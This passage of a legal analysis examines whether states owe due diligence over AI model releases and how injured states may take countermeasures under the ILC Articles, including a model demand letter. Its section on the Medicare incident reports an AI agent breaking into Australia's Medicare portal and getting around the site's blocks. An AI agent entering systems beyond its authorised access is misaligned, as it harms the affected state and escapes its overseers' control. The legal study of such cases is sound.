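*Corfu Channel* supports this reading, because the case was about mines and the Court stated the principle in general terms. Coco and Dias interpret the principle as covering harmful acts that a state knows or should know are coming from its territory, even if private actors commit them. A criminal cannot breach a rule that binds only states, so the test in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* is whether the act would have been unlawful if the territorial state had carried it out. A ransomware attack that shut down another country's hospitals would probably meet that test.

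Some governments deny that due diligence is a binding rule even for ordinary cyber operations. In 2015, a UN expert group included the *Corfu Channel* idea in a list of voluntary norms. Coco and Dias record that Finland, France and the Netherlands have described due diligence as both a principle and an obligation in this field. Israel, New Zealand and Britain have said they do not yet see enough support for a binding rule specific to cyberspace. The United States stated in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction needed for a general due diligence obligation. Many leading AI developers are American, so an affected state would often have to argue first that the duty exists.

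The environmental cases may also be a poor analogy. The Commission's separate articles on preventing transboundary harm, also from 2001, apply to activities that cause harm through their "physical consequences". Smoke crosses a border by itself, whereas most AI harm requires a person to misuse the model. Even an attack on a water supply, which has physical effects, depends on an attacker's choice after the release. Fraud and disinformation may have no physical effects.

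The territorial link also varies with the type of release. With a hosted model, criminals send requests to servers that may be in the home state, which resembles the misuse of territory in *Corfu Channel*. With open weights, an attacker may download and run the model in another country and attack from there, so that only the publication happened in the home state. An affected state would then need to rely on the duty to prevent transboundary harm, which concerns risky activities, rather than on *Corfu Channel*, which concerns acts the home state knows about.

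The injured state would also have to show that the home state could have foreseen the harm. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, an article by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, accepts that due diligence "arguably" covers the development and use of AI agents, but notes that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm and that agents may behave unpredictably. General awareness that someone might misuse a model is a weak basis for a claim, since most software can be misused. A specific warning that a named model was helping criminals to attack hospitals would be a much stronger one.

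Safety tests can support either state's case. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and some building blocks of attacks in two web browsers, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself under the tested conditions. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours of computing time on an automated search for ways around the safeguards. An affected state could use the browser results to show that the home state knew of the model's cyber skills. The home state could reply that the tests gave it reason to consider the release acceptable, at least until it learned of real misuse.

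Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle and the right to life together oblige states to regulate AI now, even though experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe. Their argument does not depend on *Corfu Channel*. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when the possible harm is serious or irreversible. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and that it extends to threats to human existence. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

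Each step is open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact scope of the precautionary principle, and the WTO's Appellate Body declined in 1998 to decide whether it had become general or customary law. The right to life is hard to apply across borders because human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's jurisdiction. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that states must also ensure that companies based on their territory do not endanger life abroad in direct and reasonably foreseeable ways. But in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights declined to hear a complaint by young people in Portugal about the emissions of 32 other countries, because those countries had no jurisdiction over the applicants.

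The argument also fits few actual releases, because it concerns human extinction and most releases that lead to a dispute are likely to threaten something smaller, such as a hospital network. And a duty to regulate leaves governments wide discretion, so a home state might satisfy it with a fairly modest law. Druzin and colleagues note that neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's AI convention directly addresses extinction. They think this gap makes an obligation more important, but it could equally suggest that governments do not think they have one.

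An affected state therefore has its best claim in the hosted case, because the attacks are under way, the home state has specific knowledge of them, and it can order the developer to stop them. A claim over an open-weight model is weaker unless the home state knew before publication that the particular model was dangerous. In either case, the affected state would be extending existing law by analogy, and the home state would have respectable arguments against the analogy.

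### When the breach occurs

Under Article 14(3), a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs, not when the state first neglects its precautions. The International Court applied this rule in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia under the Genocide Convention. It held that a state must act from the moment it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, but can be responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if it takes place. The duty to act can begin well before any breach that could justify a countermeasure.

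This is a serious obstacle in the announced case, where the release is still ten days away. The home state may already have a duty to intervene, but if the duty is to prevent harm, its inaction is not yet a breach. Article 49 permits countermeasures only against a state that "is responsible" for a wrongful act. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* also rules out anticipatory countermeasures, which a state takes before the wrong has occurred. The affected state cannot avoid this rule by showing that harm is very likely.

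The *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case shows how late the moment of breach can be. Czechoslovakia spent about a year building works to divert the Danube, and Hungary knew their purpose. The Court held that Czechoslovakia committed no wrong until it dammed the river, because it could still have abandoned the works if the two states had reached an agreement. A planned release is similar, since the developer or its government can cancel it until it happens. In some national legal systems, a party to a contract can sue as soon as the other side definitively refuses to perform. The commentary finds no general equivalent in international law, although a state that repudiates a treaty may commit a material breach of it before performance is due.

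Some lawyers think a state can breach due diligence before any damage occurs, because a duty to take reasonable care governs conduct and a state breaks it by being careless. Judge Joan Donoghue took this view in a 2015 separate opinion in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. The view is logically attractive and would help affected states considerably, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 14(3) unless the affected state can identify a specific precaution that the law required by a specific time.

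Duties to assess a risk and to notify other states are precautions of that kind, and a state can breach either one before the feared harm occurs. In the 2015 case, Costa Rica built a road along a river on the Nicaraguan border without first assessing its environmental impact. Nicaragua did not prove that the road had caused significant harm, but the Court still found that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the impact. In *Pulp Mills*, Uruguay broke a treaty by authorising the mills before informing the joint river commission, although Argentina failed to prove unlawful pollution.

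In the announced case, the affected state could therefore argue that the home state should have required an assessment of the model's foreign effects and shared the results before the release. If this duty existed, the home state might break it during the ten days. But the customary duty to assess comes from cases about environmental damage, and the duty to notify in *Pulp Mills* came from a treaty. The affected state would be extending both duties to a product that the home state may not license. A formal approval like the one the press reported for GPT-5.6 Sol would help the affected state's argument, because the home state could have required an assessment before making that official decision.

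This argument would support only a limited response, because a countermeasure may seek no more than the breached duty requires. If the home state wrongly skipped an assessment, the affected state could press for an assessment and for the information it should have received, but not for a permanent ban on the model. The response would also have to be proportionate to a procedural failure that had not yet harmed anyone.

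It could still use the ten days to send the home state its evidence, so that government could not easily claim later that it did not know. It could also take measures that break no obligation, or consider pleading necessity, which does not depend on a prior wrong.

Timing is less of a problem in the hosted case. The commentary gives *Trail Smelter* as an example of a breach that lasted as long as the pollution did. If the home state knows that criminals are using a model to attack hospitals and does nothing, its breach can continue as long as the attacks do.

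### The Medicare incident

On the published facts, the United States probably did not violate international law when an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026.

Nothing published suggests that American officials instructed the company to enter the portal or later adopted the intrusion as their own, so Articles 8 and 11 do not apply. Article 5 does not apply either, because the company was not exercising public authority.

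Australia's position on due diligence is cautious. It has said that a state should take reasonable steps if it is aware of an internationally wrongful act that originates on its territory and is able to stop it. OpenAI discovered the intrusion only in August, so the US government could hardly have known of it in June. Even after August, OpenAI's knowledge did not amount to knowledge by the government.

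A better argument would focus on regulation. Just Security argues that states should seek to prevent or mitigate cross-border harm from agents, whether from misuse or malfunction. Australia could say that a diligent state would not have let a company test an experimental agent on the open internet without strict containment and a duty to report accidents. The United States would reply that it recognises no such obligation, that this particular behaviour was hard to foresee, and that the damage was small. Australia would have difficulty meeting the threshold of serious harm, since its own deputy prime minister had played down the impact.

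The company's delay in informing Australia does not establish a breach by the United States either. Albania was responsible in *Corfu Channel* because it knew of the mines and failed to warn the ships. Australia would have a comparable complaint if American officials had learned of the intrusion in August and kept silent, but without evidence of that, the failure to warn was the company's.

A repeat incident would be harder to excuse, because the United States has now had public notice that an American company's agent can get around blocks on a foreign government's website. If the United States left precautions entirely to the companies and a similar agent did serious damage, Australia could argue that the harm was foreseeable and that reasonable steps had been available.

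### Which states are injured

Only an injured state has a clear right to take countermeasures, and Article 42 defines "injured state" narrowly. A state is injured if another state breaks an obligation owed to it individually. This covers obligations under treaties between two states and can cover customary duties. If a home state fails to stop attacks on hospitals in one country, that country is injured in this sense.

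If criminals use the same hosted model against hospitals in 30 countries, the home state arguably breaches a separate duty to each country, much as it might if a smelter on its territory damaged farms in two neighbouring states. Each country would then be injured, but would have to prove its own damage and meet the conditions for countermeasures itself.

Some duties are collective, which means a state owes them to a group of states or to the international community as a whole. A breach of a collective duty injures a state only if it affects that state in a way that sets it apart from the others. The commentary's example is pollution of the high seas, which injures the coastal states whose beaches become toxic or whose fisheries have to close. If a home state's negligence over AI breached a collective duty, a country whose water supply failed as a result would be injured, but a country that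 was merely exposed to the same model probably would not be.

Article 42 makes an exception for obligations that depend on every party's performance, such as those in a disarmament treaty. If one party breaks such an obligation in a way that radically changes the position of all the others, they all count as injured, even if none has suffered measurable damage. No such treaty exists for AI, but if governments agreed to limit the training of certain models on condition that everyone else did so, a serious violation by one could entitle every other party to take countermeasures.

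The right-to-life argument is weaker than it appears because states generally owe human rights obligations to all the parties to a treaty, or to the international community, rather than to one neighbour. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right that states must regulate catastrophic AI risks, most countries facing such a risk might have only the more limited rights of non-injured states.

Under Article 48, a state that is not injured may invoke a breach of a collective obligation. It may demand that the responsible state stop the breach and give assurances that it will not repeat it, and it may claim reparation for the injured state or for the people whom the obligation protects. The International Court of Justice held in its climate opinion that states owe the customary duty to protect the climate system to the international community as a whole. Whether a duty concerning AI would also be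 owed to that community would depend on the danger. A model that could help to start a pandemic threatens a common interest more obviously than one that helps to defraud a single country's banks.

### Countermeasures by other states

The right to make such a demand does not necessarily include a right to take countermeasures if the responsible state ignores it. Article 54 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) preserves the right of uninjured states to take "lawful measures", but does not settle whether these include countermeasures. According to the commentary, state practice was sparse, involved a limited number of states, and did not show that uninjured states had a clearly recognised right to take countermeasures.

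Some of the practice breached treaties. In 1998 European governments banned flights by Yugoslavia's national airline in response to repression in Kosovo. Britain's aviation agreement with Yugoslavia required a year's notice of termination. Britain at first planned to give that notice but then banned the flights at once, saying that President Slobodan Milošević's government had forfeited the right to insist on the notice period "on moral and political grounds". Because this reason was not clearly legal, the episode is weak evidence that Britain believed in a right to take countermeasures on behalf of others.

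Governments have since addressed the question in statements on international law in cyberspace. Some discuss a narrower idea, in which the injured state asks others for help.

| Government | Position on countermeasures by states that are not injured |
| --- | --- |
| Estonia (2019) | They may take countermeasures to support the state that a cyber operation directly affects |
| France (2019) | International law does not allow them |
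| New Zealand (2020) | Open to the idea that a victim may ask others for help with proportionate countermeasures in limited circumstances |
| Canada (2022) | There is not yet enough practice to support them, though states may assist an injured state at its request |
| Britain (2022) | States should consider how the law could accommodate an injured state's call for a collective response |
| Costa Rica (2023) | They are allowed if the injured state asks, or if the breach concerns an obligation to the international community |
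| Ireland (2023) | They are allowed in limited circumstances, in particular after breaches of the most fundamental rules |

None of these statements was about AI releases, and the governments that accept collective countermeasures do so on different grounds. Estonia's position could cover help for a country whose hospitals were under attack, but Ireland's might not, because a failure to supervise an AI developer does not normally breach a fundamental rule such as the ban on aggression or genocide.

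The dispute over collective countermeasures matters most for small states. A country with little trade and few technical resources may have no countermeasure that would influence the United States or China, but a group of its allies might. Supporters of a collective right argue that without it, mainly powerful states can use countermeasures effectively. Opponents fear that powerful states would use the right most, and would decide for themselves who was at fault in disputes that had not harmed them.

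Until state practice is clearer, an ally that breaks an obligation on behalf of an injured state takes a legal risk. Canada's position suggests a safer approach, in which the injured state takes the countermeasure and its allies supply expertise. Even if they are not injured themselves, allies can also apply their own domestic law to the developer or take unfriendly measures that break no obligation.

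## The duties to demand, notify and offer to negotiate

Before an injured state breaks an obligation to the home state as a countermeasure, it must follow Article 52(1) of the Articles. Subparagraph (a) requires it to call on the home state to stop the wrong and repair it. Subparagraph (b) requires it to notify the home state of any decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. Lawyers agree more readily that customary law requires the demand than that it requires the notice and the offer. The exception for urgent countermeasures in Article 52(2) applies only to subparagraph (b), so a state relying on it must still make the demand.

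According to the commentary in *Countermeasures*, these duties exist because countermeasures are exceptional and can have serious consequences. The other state should therefore know of the claim and have some opportunity to respond before it is subjected to countermeasures.

### The demand

The injured state must send the demand to the responsible state. Article 52 does not specify which official has to send it. A foreign minister can speak for the state, as can an ambassador acting on instructions, but a hospital or a provincial police force would normally need the foreign ministry to take up its complaint. If criminals use the same hosted model against several countries, each injured state has a separate claim and should send its own demand or sign a joint one.

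Article 52(1)(a) refers to Article 43 for the content of the demand. The injured state must give notice of its claim, and may specify what the responsible state should do to end the wrong and what form reparation should take, so a demand is valid without a detailed remedy. But one view in the International Law Commission's debates in 2000 was that the wording must leave the other state in no doubt about how serious the matter is. A statement of concern about AI safety would probably not be enough, because the home state could not tell from it that another state held it responsible for a breach.

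A notice of claim needs no particular form. James Crawford, who guided the final drafting as the Commission's special rapporteur, noted that most members did not think it had to be in writing. The commentary to Article 43 infers from a 1992 case between Nauru and Australia that notice is sufficient if the responsible state knew of the claim from the claimant's communications, even if the only evidence of them is press reports of speeches or meetings. A dated written notice is still much easier to prove.

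A complaint to the developer is not a demand on the home state. The developer cannot answer for its government, so its refusal to act is not a refusal by the government. When Australia's prime minister complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the Medicare intrusion, he was not making a claim against the United States. Sending the US government a copy would have helped to prove what that government knew, but the complaint would have become a demand only if Australia had also alleged a breach by the United States and asked for a remedy. An affected state can approach both, and the developer of a hosted model may be able to stop the harm before the two foreign ministries have spoken.

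A warning sent before the release, as in the announced case, is not a demand either, because there may not yet be a wrong to stop or repair. If the developer then releases the model and the harm follows, the affected state should send a new demand rather than rely on the earlier warning.

The home state may comply, dispute the facts, ask for more evidence or deny that it had any duty. If it stops the wrongful act and makes full reparation, the injured state has no ground for countermeasures. If it denies the claim, the injured state may take countermeasures at its own risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for a reply, so the time the injured state allows should depend on the demand. A government may be able to get a developer to suspend some accounts within a day or two, but it could need months to assess a claim for compensation.

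### The notice and the offer

The injured state sends the notice once it has decided to take countermeasures. Crawford's 2000 draft would have required the injured state to notify the other state of "the countermeasures it intends to take". Some members thought revealing the exact measures could be counterproductive, and the final text requires notice only of "any decision to take countermeasures". Read literally, this would let a state announce its decision without describing the measure.

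That reading fits poorly with the purpose of the notice. According to the commentary in *Countermeasures*, the target should have the chance to reconsider its position "faced with the proposed countermeasures", and it can hardly do so without knowing roughly what they are. An injured state should therefore name the obligation it plans to suspend, unless disclosure would defeat the measure. A state that plans to suspend a procurement agreement loses little by saying so. But if it plans to freeze assets, the home state could move them first, which is one reason for the exception for urgent countermeasures.

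The injured state can send the demand and the notice close together or combine them in one letter. If the two governments have already negotiated at length and the injured state has made its claim clear, it need not repeat the demand. Both the demand and the notice must still come before the countermeasure.

It is uncertain how long a state must wait between giving notice and taking countermeasures. In its draft commentary of July 2001, the International Law Commission (2001) acknowledged that this period "may be short". The final commentary omits those words but does not set a longer period, so the omission is only weak evidence that the Commission wanted states to wait. A letter that arrives an hour before a trade agreement lapses would give the home state no real opportunity to respond, but a week might be ample if the home state has already spent a month studying the evidence.

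The offer to negotiate must also come from the injured state and go to the responsible state. Crawford's draft said the injured state must "agree to negotiate in good faith". Bruno Simma, a German member, suggested "offer" instead, because "agree" might imply that the two states had to conclude an agreement to negotiate. The final wording means that the home state cannot block a countermeasure by refusing to meet. Article 52 does not say what the offer must contain, but the offer should at least identify the subject of the talks and someone with authority to conduct them. An offer to discuss only when the home state will comply with the injured state's demands would be hard to defend as an offer to negotiate.

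The home state might reply that it would rather go to court. In the debate recorded in the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2646th meeting* (2000), Constantin Economides, a Greek member, asked whether the injured state could still take countermeasures if the other state denied the breach and proposed to refer the dispute immediately to the International Court of Justice or to arbitration. Crawford answered that it could not if the wrongful act had ceased. The final Article 52(3) bars countermeasures only if the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is pending before a court or tribunal that can bind both states. In the hosted case, a home state that proposed arbitration but let the attacks on hospitals continue would remain open to countermeasures.

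### The three leading cases

The duty to make a demand is the oldest of these requirements. In October 1914, Portuguese troops at the frontier post of Naulilaa, in what is now Angola, killed a German official and two officers. Portugal was then neutral in the First World War. Carroll, in *The Naulilaa Case (Port. v. F.R.G.)*, attributes the killings to a series of miscommunications, including poor translation and interpreting. Germany did not ask Portugal for satisfaction. In December, troops from German South West Africa attacked Naulilaa and other Portuguese posts, six in all according to *L'affaire Naulilaa entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne, 1914-1933* (2013).

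An arbitral tribunal held in 1928 that Germany's attack was not a lawful reprisal. Portugal had committed no prior wrong, because the killings resulted from a misunderstanding. Germany had made no demand, and its response was out of all proportion to the incident. The published case report, *Portugal v. Germany* (1932), lists the "necessity of previous attempts to secure redress" among the subjects of the award.

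*Naulilaa* is an imperfect precedent for a trade or data measure because it concerned armed reprisals, which are now unlawful. The tribunal reasoned that only necessity could justify force, and that force was not necessary until a demand had failed. But the facts of the case also support requiring a demand before peaceful measures. If Germany had asked for an explanation, it might have learned that the killings were a mistake. A state that blames a foreign model for an attack could be mistaken too. The home state might show that the criminals had used a different model, or that it had already ordered the developer to close their accounts.

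The *Air Services* arbitration of 1978 concerned the offer of talks more than the demand. Pan American World Airways (Pan Am), a US airline, wanted to fly from the American west coast to Paris and move its passengers to a smaller aircraft in London. France refused permission because it believed that the aviation agreement between the two countries did not allow a change of aircraft in a third country. The United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978) gives the sequence:

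| Date in 1978 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 14 March | The French aviation authority rejected Pan Am's plan |
| 22 March | The US embassy in Paris asked the French foreign ministry to reconsider, and talks followed |
| 3 May | French police surrounded a Pan Am aircraft in Paris and sent it back to London with its passengers still on board |
| 4 May | The United States proposed binding arbitration, with Pan Am's flights to continue in the meantime |
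| 9 May | A US regulator ordered two French airlines to file their flight schedules |
| 13 May | France accepted arbitration in principle, but objected that the US had acted before exhausting direct negotiations |
| 31 May | The regulator issued an order to stop Air France's three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris via Montreal from 12 July |
| 11 July | The two governments signed an arbitration agreement, and the regulator had to cancel its orders |

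The United States asked France to change its position almost seven weeks before the first order and proposed arbitration five days before it. The order against Air France's flights gave France six weeks to respond and never took effect.

The tribunal found that Pan Am was entitled to change aircraft in London and that the United States had been entitled to act as it did. The two governments had agreed that the second finding would be only advisory. On proportionality, the tribunal considered the principle at stake in American aviation policy as well as the airlines' losses, and found that the US measures were not clearly disproportionate. Paul Reuter, one of the three arbitrators, accepted this legal approach but had serious doubts about the result.

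France's objection about negotiations raised the question of whether a state must finish talking before it takes countermeasures. In *Air Services Arbitration France v. US* (2016), an extract published by IILJ, a New York University institute, the tribunal held that it could not lay down a rule against countermeasures during negotiations, especially when the state taking them also offered a procedure that could speed up a solution. Even the duty to consult in the aviation agreement did not amount to such a ban. The tribunal reached this view although it found it "tempting" to say that negotiating states have a general duty not to aggravate their dispute. It expected states to use countermeasures with moderation and to make a genuine effort to settle the dispute.

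In the hosted case, then, an injured state could begin a countermeasure while still negotiating with the home state. Its position would be stronger if it had also proposed a quick way to settle the facts, such as a joint technical examination of the model. The two governments could agree on a temporary compromise in the meantime, as France and the United States did when they let Pan Am operate 95 flights in each direction before the award. For a hosted model, the developer might keep the service running but disable the functions that the attackers were using.

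*Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* gives the clearest judicial support for a prior demand. Hungary suspended its work on the joint Danube dams in 1989, citing environmental damage. Czechoslovakia repeatedly asked Hungary to resume the work, which a 1977 treaty required, before diverting the river in October 1992. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split. It argued mainly that the diversion was lawful in itself, and as a fallback that it was a lawful countermeasure.

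In its 1997 judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a countermeasure is lawful only if the injured state has first called on the other state to stop its wrongful conduct or make reparation. The Court found that Czechoslovakia's repeated requests met this condition, but that the diversion failed the separate test of proportionality. The Court did not list notice of the countermeasure or an offer to negotiate among the conditions, even though it cited the Commission's 1996 draft, which required negotiation.

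The three cases therefore provide uneven support for Article 52(1). *Naulilaa* and *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* both require a demand. The commentary also cites *Air Services* for this requirement, but the cited passage mainly concerns negotiation. None of the three holds that a countermeasure is unlawful just because the state gave no separate notice of it.

### From waiting for talks to offering them

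The Commission's 1996 draft was much stricter about negotiation than the final Articles. It required an injured state to negotiate before taking countermeasures, although the state could take "interim measures of protection" to preserve its rights. A state that became the target of countermeasures could also take the dispute to binding arbitration. Alain Pellet, a French member, later dismissed this link to arbitration as naive, because most states would never accept it. Other members wanted to keep it, because otherwise the injured state would judge its own claim.

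| Text | Steps before countermeasures | What the injured state could do during talks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 draft | Negotiate | Take interim measures of protection |
| Crawford's main proposal, 2000 | Send a reasoned request, give notice of the intended measures and agree to negotiate | Take provisional countermeasures, and full ones if talks failed within a reasonable time |
| Drafting Committee's text, August 2000 | Make a demand, give notice of the decision and offer to negotiate | Take provisional and urgent countermeasures, but no others while talks continued in good faith and without undue delay |
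| Final text, 2001 | Make a demand, give notice of the decision and offer to negotiate | Take any countermeasure that meets the other conditions |

As an example of a provisional countermeasure, Crawford said that an injured state could immediately stop the responsible state from moving assets out of the country, but could not seize them until talks had failed. Critics replied that a provisional countermeasure had all the elements of a full one, so the distinction would not work in practice.

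Members also disagreed about the order of the steps. Pellet thought it too rigid to require notice of countermeasures before negotiations had started. He wanted the injured state to make a reasoned demand, then negotiate, and only then announce its planned countermeasures. Crawford at one point accepted a suggestion to delete the notice requirement, but the Drafting Committee kept it. Crawford had also offered a shorter alternative under which the injured state could take countermeasures once the other state had "failed or refused" to meet its demand. Pellet firmly opposed it because it dropped the duty to negotiate.

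The August 2000 text would have banned most countermeasures during genuine talks. The United States objected that this contradicted *Air Services* and would let a state in breach control when countermeasures could begin. In 2001 the Commission removed the ban and the word "provisional", and kept only the exception for urgent countermeasures.

This history makes it difficult to argue that Article 52 contains an implied waiting period until talks fail, because the Commission considered such a rule and removed it. The change matters most when the harm is ongoing. Under the August 2000 text, a home state could have held apparently serious meetings for weeks while criminals kept using the model against hospitals, and the injured state would have had to prove bad faith or undue delay before it could take most countermeasures. The drawback is that a powerful state can now offer talks and take countermeasures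 before the talks have had much chance to work.

### A model letter for the hosted case

Suppose criminals have been using a hosted model to attack hospitals in the injured state for ten days, and the home state has known about the attacks for five. On 14 March, the injured state's foreign ministry could deliver the following letter to the home state's embassy, with a copy to the home state's foreign ministry.

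> Since 4 March, criminals have used a model hosted in your country to attack computer systems at eleven of our hospitals. On 9 March our cyber security agency gave yours the account details and technical records that link the attacks to the model. The attacks have continued every day, and we know of no step your government has taken to stop them. International law requires your government to take reasonable steps when it knows that activities on its territory are seriously harming another state. Your government has not done so since 9 March, and we hold it responsible for that failure. We attach our evidence and a list of the hospitals' losses. We call on your government to ensure by noon on 21 March that the developer suspends the accounts and functions the attackers are using, or takes equally effective steps. We also ask for the records our hospitals need to find and remove the intruders,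 and for compensation for the losses caused by your government's failure to act. We have decided that, if the breach continues after that time, we will suspend Article 12 of our digital trade agreement, which guarantees your software companies equal treatment in our public contracts. We will end the suspension once your government has met its obligations. We offer to open negotiations immediately. Our deputy foreign minister can meet your representatives in person or by video from tomorrow, and this offer will remain open even if the suspension begins.

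In the second paragraph, the injured state accuses the home state of failing to act, not of carrying out the attacks. The accusation relies on the *Corfu Channel* principle, and the home state might deny that the principle applies to AI or cyber operations. The injured state could anticipate this by quoting any earlier statement in which the home state accepted such a duty.

Article 43 does not require the injured state to attach evidence, and the Commission dropped Crawford's phrase "reasoned request". But a home state that receives only an accusation can plausibly reply that it does not know which accounts to investigate. If some of the evidence comes from intelligence sources, the injured state could give the home state a summary and show the details privately to a few officials.

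The action a state demands must match the duty it invokes. Due diligence requires reasonable steps, so in the letter the injured state lets the home state choose another effective method and does not insist that the developer withdraw the model worldwide. For the same reason, the injured state does not seek payment for damage that occurred before the home state could have known of the attacks.

The planned measure is temporary and concerns software, which makes it easier to defend than a suspension of fishing rights. The ministry's lawyers would need to check that the agreement does not rule out countermeasures. If the letter said only that "all options remain open", the home state could argue that it had received no notice of a decision.

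Suppose the home state replied on 20 March that the developer had closed the accounts and the attacks had stopped, but the state refused to pay anything. The breach would have ended, leaving only the claim for reparation. The injured state could still take countermeasures to obtain reparation, unless the dispute was already before a court or tribunal with power to bind both sides. But because it had announced the suspension in response to a continuing breach, it should send a new notice and consider whether a smaller measure would be enough.

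## Whether these duties bind, and what ignoring them costs

The model letter follows the steps in Article 52, which is not part of a treaty, so those steps bind an injured state only if they are also customary international law. The evidence that they are is much stronger for the demand than for the notice or the offer to negotiate. Countermeasures were contentious even within the Commission. According to the United Nations record of a debate in 2000, one member, James Kateka, reminded his colleagues that the Commission had called countermeasures the most difficult and controversial aspect of state responsibility in its own earlier commentary.

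### The demand

International courts and tribunals have supported the demand more firmly than any other step, but there is less evidence of what governments do. The commentary in *Countermeasures* says only that the demand "appears to reflect a general practice", and its footnote cites a single book from 1997.

Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, Crawford's predecessor as special rapporteur, had reviewed that practice in 1992. According to Dias's paper for Chatham House, he found exceptional cases in which states had urgently frozen assets without first making a demand. In those cases the governments had already exchanged accusations, so a formal demand would have added little. In the overwhelming majority of incidents, the injured state had made a demand first. Arangio-Ruiz concluded that custom requires one even in urgent cases.

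At least five governments (the United States, Britain, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica) take a different view of cyber operations, saying that an injured state may exceptionally act without a demand if the need is urgent. Dias argues in the Chatham House paper that these statements have not changed the law, which would take more practice and more evidence that states regard the exception as lawful. That seems right, since five statements are not a general practice. Urgency is also a poor reason to omit a demand, because making one is so easy. In Dias's view, an injured state can rely on a general condemnation it made earlier, or on a collective protest such as the UN General Assembly's condemnation of Russia in 2022.

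An earlier condemnation would be less useful after an AI release, because it would probably concern the criminals or the developer rather than the home state's failure to act.

Skipping the demand is also riskier after an AI release than in an ordinary cyber dispute. A government knows about hacking it carries out itself, but it may not know that attackers are misusing a model its companies host. Under the *Corfu Channel* principle, it commits no wrong until it knows, or should know, of the attacks. If the affected state says nothing, the home state can argue both that it had no chance to comply and that it had not yet broken any rule.

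*Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chinese and European lawyers in a joint expert group both accepted that the demand requirement applies to cyber operations, even urgent ones. The experts did not speak for their governments, but their agreement suggests that if an affected state skipped the demand, it would find the omission hard to defend to either China or Europe.

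### The notice and the offer to negotiate

Governments had more doubts about the other steps. Many of these doubts appear in the United Nations' *State responsibility*, a compilation of comments on the 1996 draft. The United States made the broadest objection, that the chapter on countermeasures imposed restrictions that custom did not support. In its submission, reprinted online as *Comments on the Draft Articles on State Responsibility* (2017), the United States also complained more generally that in many instances the Commission had not codified existing custom.

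Other governments raised narrower points:

- The Czech Republic noted that the articles on countermeasures had emerged from a controversial debate, and asked the Commission to review them "very carefully and cautiously". It was not asking for a freer hand. A United Nations record from 2000 lists it among the states that stressed that countermeasures were not an automatic response to a breach.
- Ireland accepted that an injured state should normally negotiate first, because states must settle disputes peacefully. It wanted an exception for states that had to act at once to preserve their interests, and thought governments unlikely to accept any wider duty.
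- Singapore said that one draft article did not seem to reflect state practice or custom. Dias counts this among the doubts about the conditions in general, but the article in question listed forbidden countermeasures and had nothing to do with notice or negotiation.
- Britain wanted to drop the detailed articles on countermeasures altogether.

Some governments wanted more procedural requirements. According to the same United Nations compilation, the Nordic countries would have allowed countermeasures only after the other state had refused an offer to settle the dispute, if necessary through a binding procedure. France proposed that the injured state disclose the nature of its planned measures.

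These comments addressed the 1996 draft, which was stricter about negotiation and arbitration than the final Article 52, so they are weaker evidence against the final version than they appear. Ireland's comment is compatible with most of the final version. Of the commenting states, only the United States denied in general terms that custom supported the procedure.

Later practice has not settled the question. The Chatham House paper finds nothing in the *Air Services* award or other cases to show that a state must give notice and offer to negotiate before taking a countermeasure, and notes that several states have consistently rejected a strict duty to do so. A state that objects persistently while a customary rule is forming is generally not bound by it, so even if the notice requirement became customary law, the United States might claim to be exempt.

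Dias therefore proposes that an injured state should generally give notice and offer talks, but may skip both if they would defeat the countermeasure's purpose and the two states can still settle the dispute peacefully. This rule would be workable, but it is one lawyer's proposal, and an injured state that relied on it would be taking a risk.

The duty to offer negotiations has a firmer basis than the duty to give notice in one respect, because the UN Charter obliges states to settle their disputes peacefully. A state that refused all talks would have difficulty defending its conduct, whatever the status of Article 52. But the Charter does not say that the offer must come before a countermeasure. Chen and colleagues report that the Chinese team wanted a stricter rule, under which an injured state would first have to try some available means of settlement, even in urgent cases. A request to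 negotiate would be enough, and the state would not have to exhaust the available means.

### National positions on cyber operations

Governments have since returned to the subject, mostly in official statements on how international law applies to cyber operations.

| Government | General rule on warning the other state | Exception claimed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia (2020) | No stated rule on notice | None stated |
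| Canada (2022) | State practice must still define the scope of notification | None stated |
| Costa Rica (2023), Italy and Switzerland (2021) | Make a demand first | Urgency |
| France (2019) | Give notice first | Urgency, where the state must protect its rights |
| Israel (2020) | No absolute duty to give notice | Speed, and the risk that the target will block the operation |
| Netherlands (2019) | Give notice first | Urgency, where the state must enforce its rights and prevent further damage |
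| United Kingdom (2018 and 2021) | No duty to make a demand or give notice in every case | Secrecy, for responses to covert intrusions or responses that use covert capabilities |
| United States (2021) | Make a demand first | Urgency |

France and the Netherlands stay close to Article 52, which has an exception for urgent countermeasures. Britain goes further and treats the need for secrecy as a reason to give no warning even when there is time for one, though it says that acting without warning must itself be necessary and proportionate. Chen and colleagues list Britain and Israel with France, the Netherlands, Sweden and Costa Rica as governments that apply the urgency exception to cyber operations. But Britain and Israel differ from the other four because they deny that the duty to warn is absolute.

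Australia's position is especially relevant because of the Medicare intrusion. In a passage of its 2020 statement reproduced by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, Australia says that countermeasures in cyberspace must be proportionate and may not amount to a use of force. The passage does not mention notice, which leaves Australia uncommitted on whether to give it.

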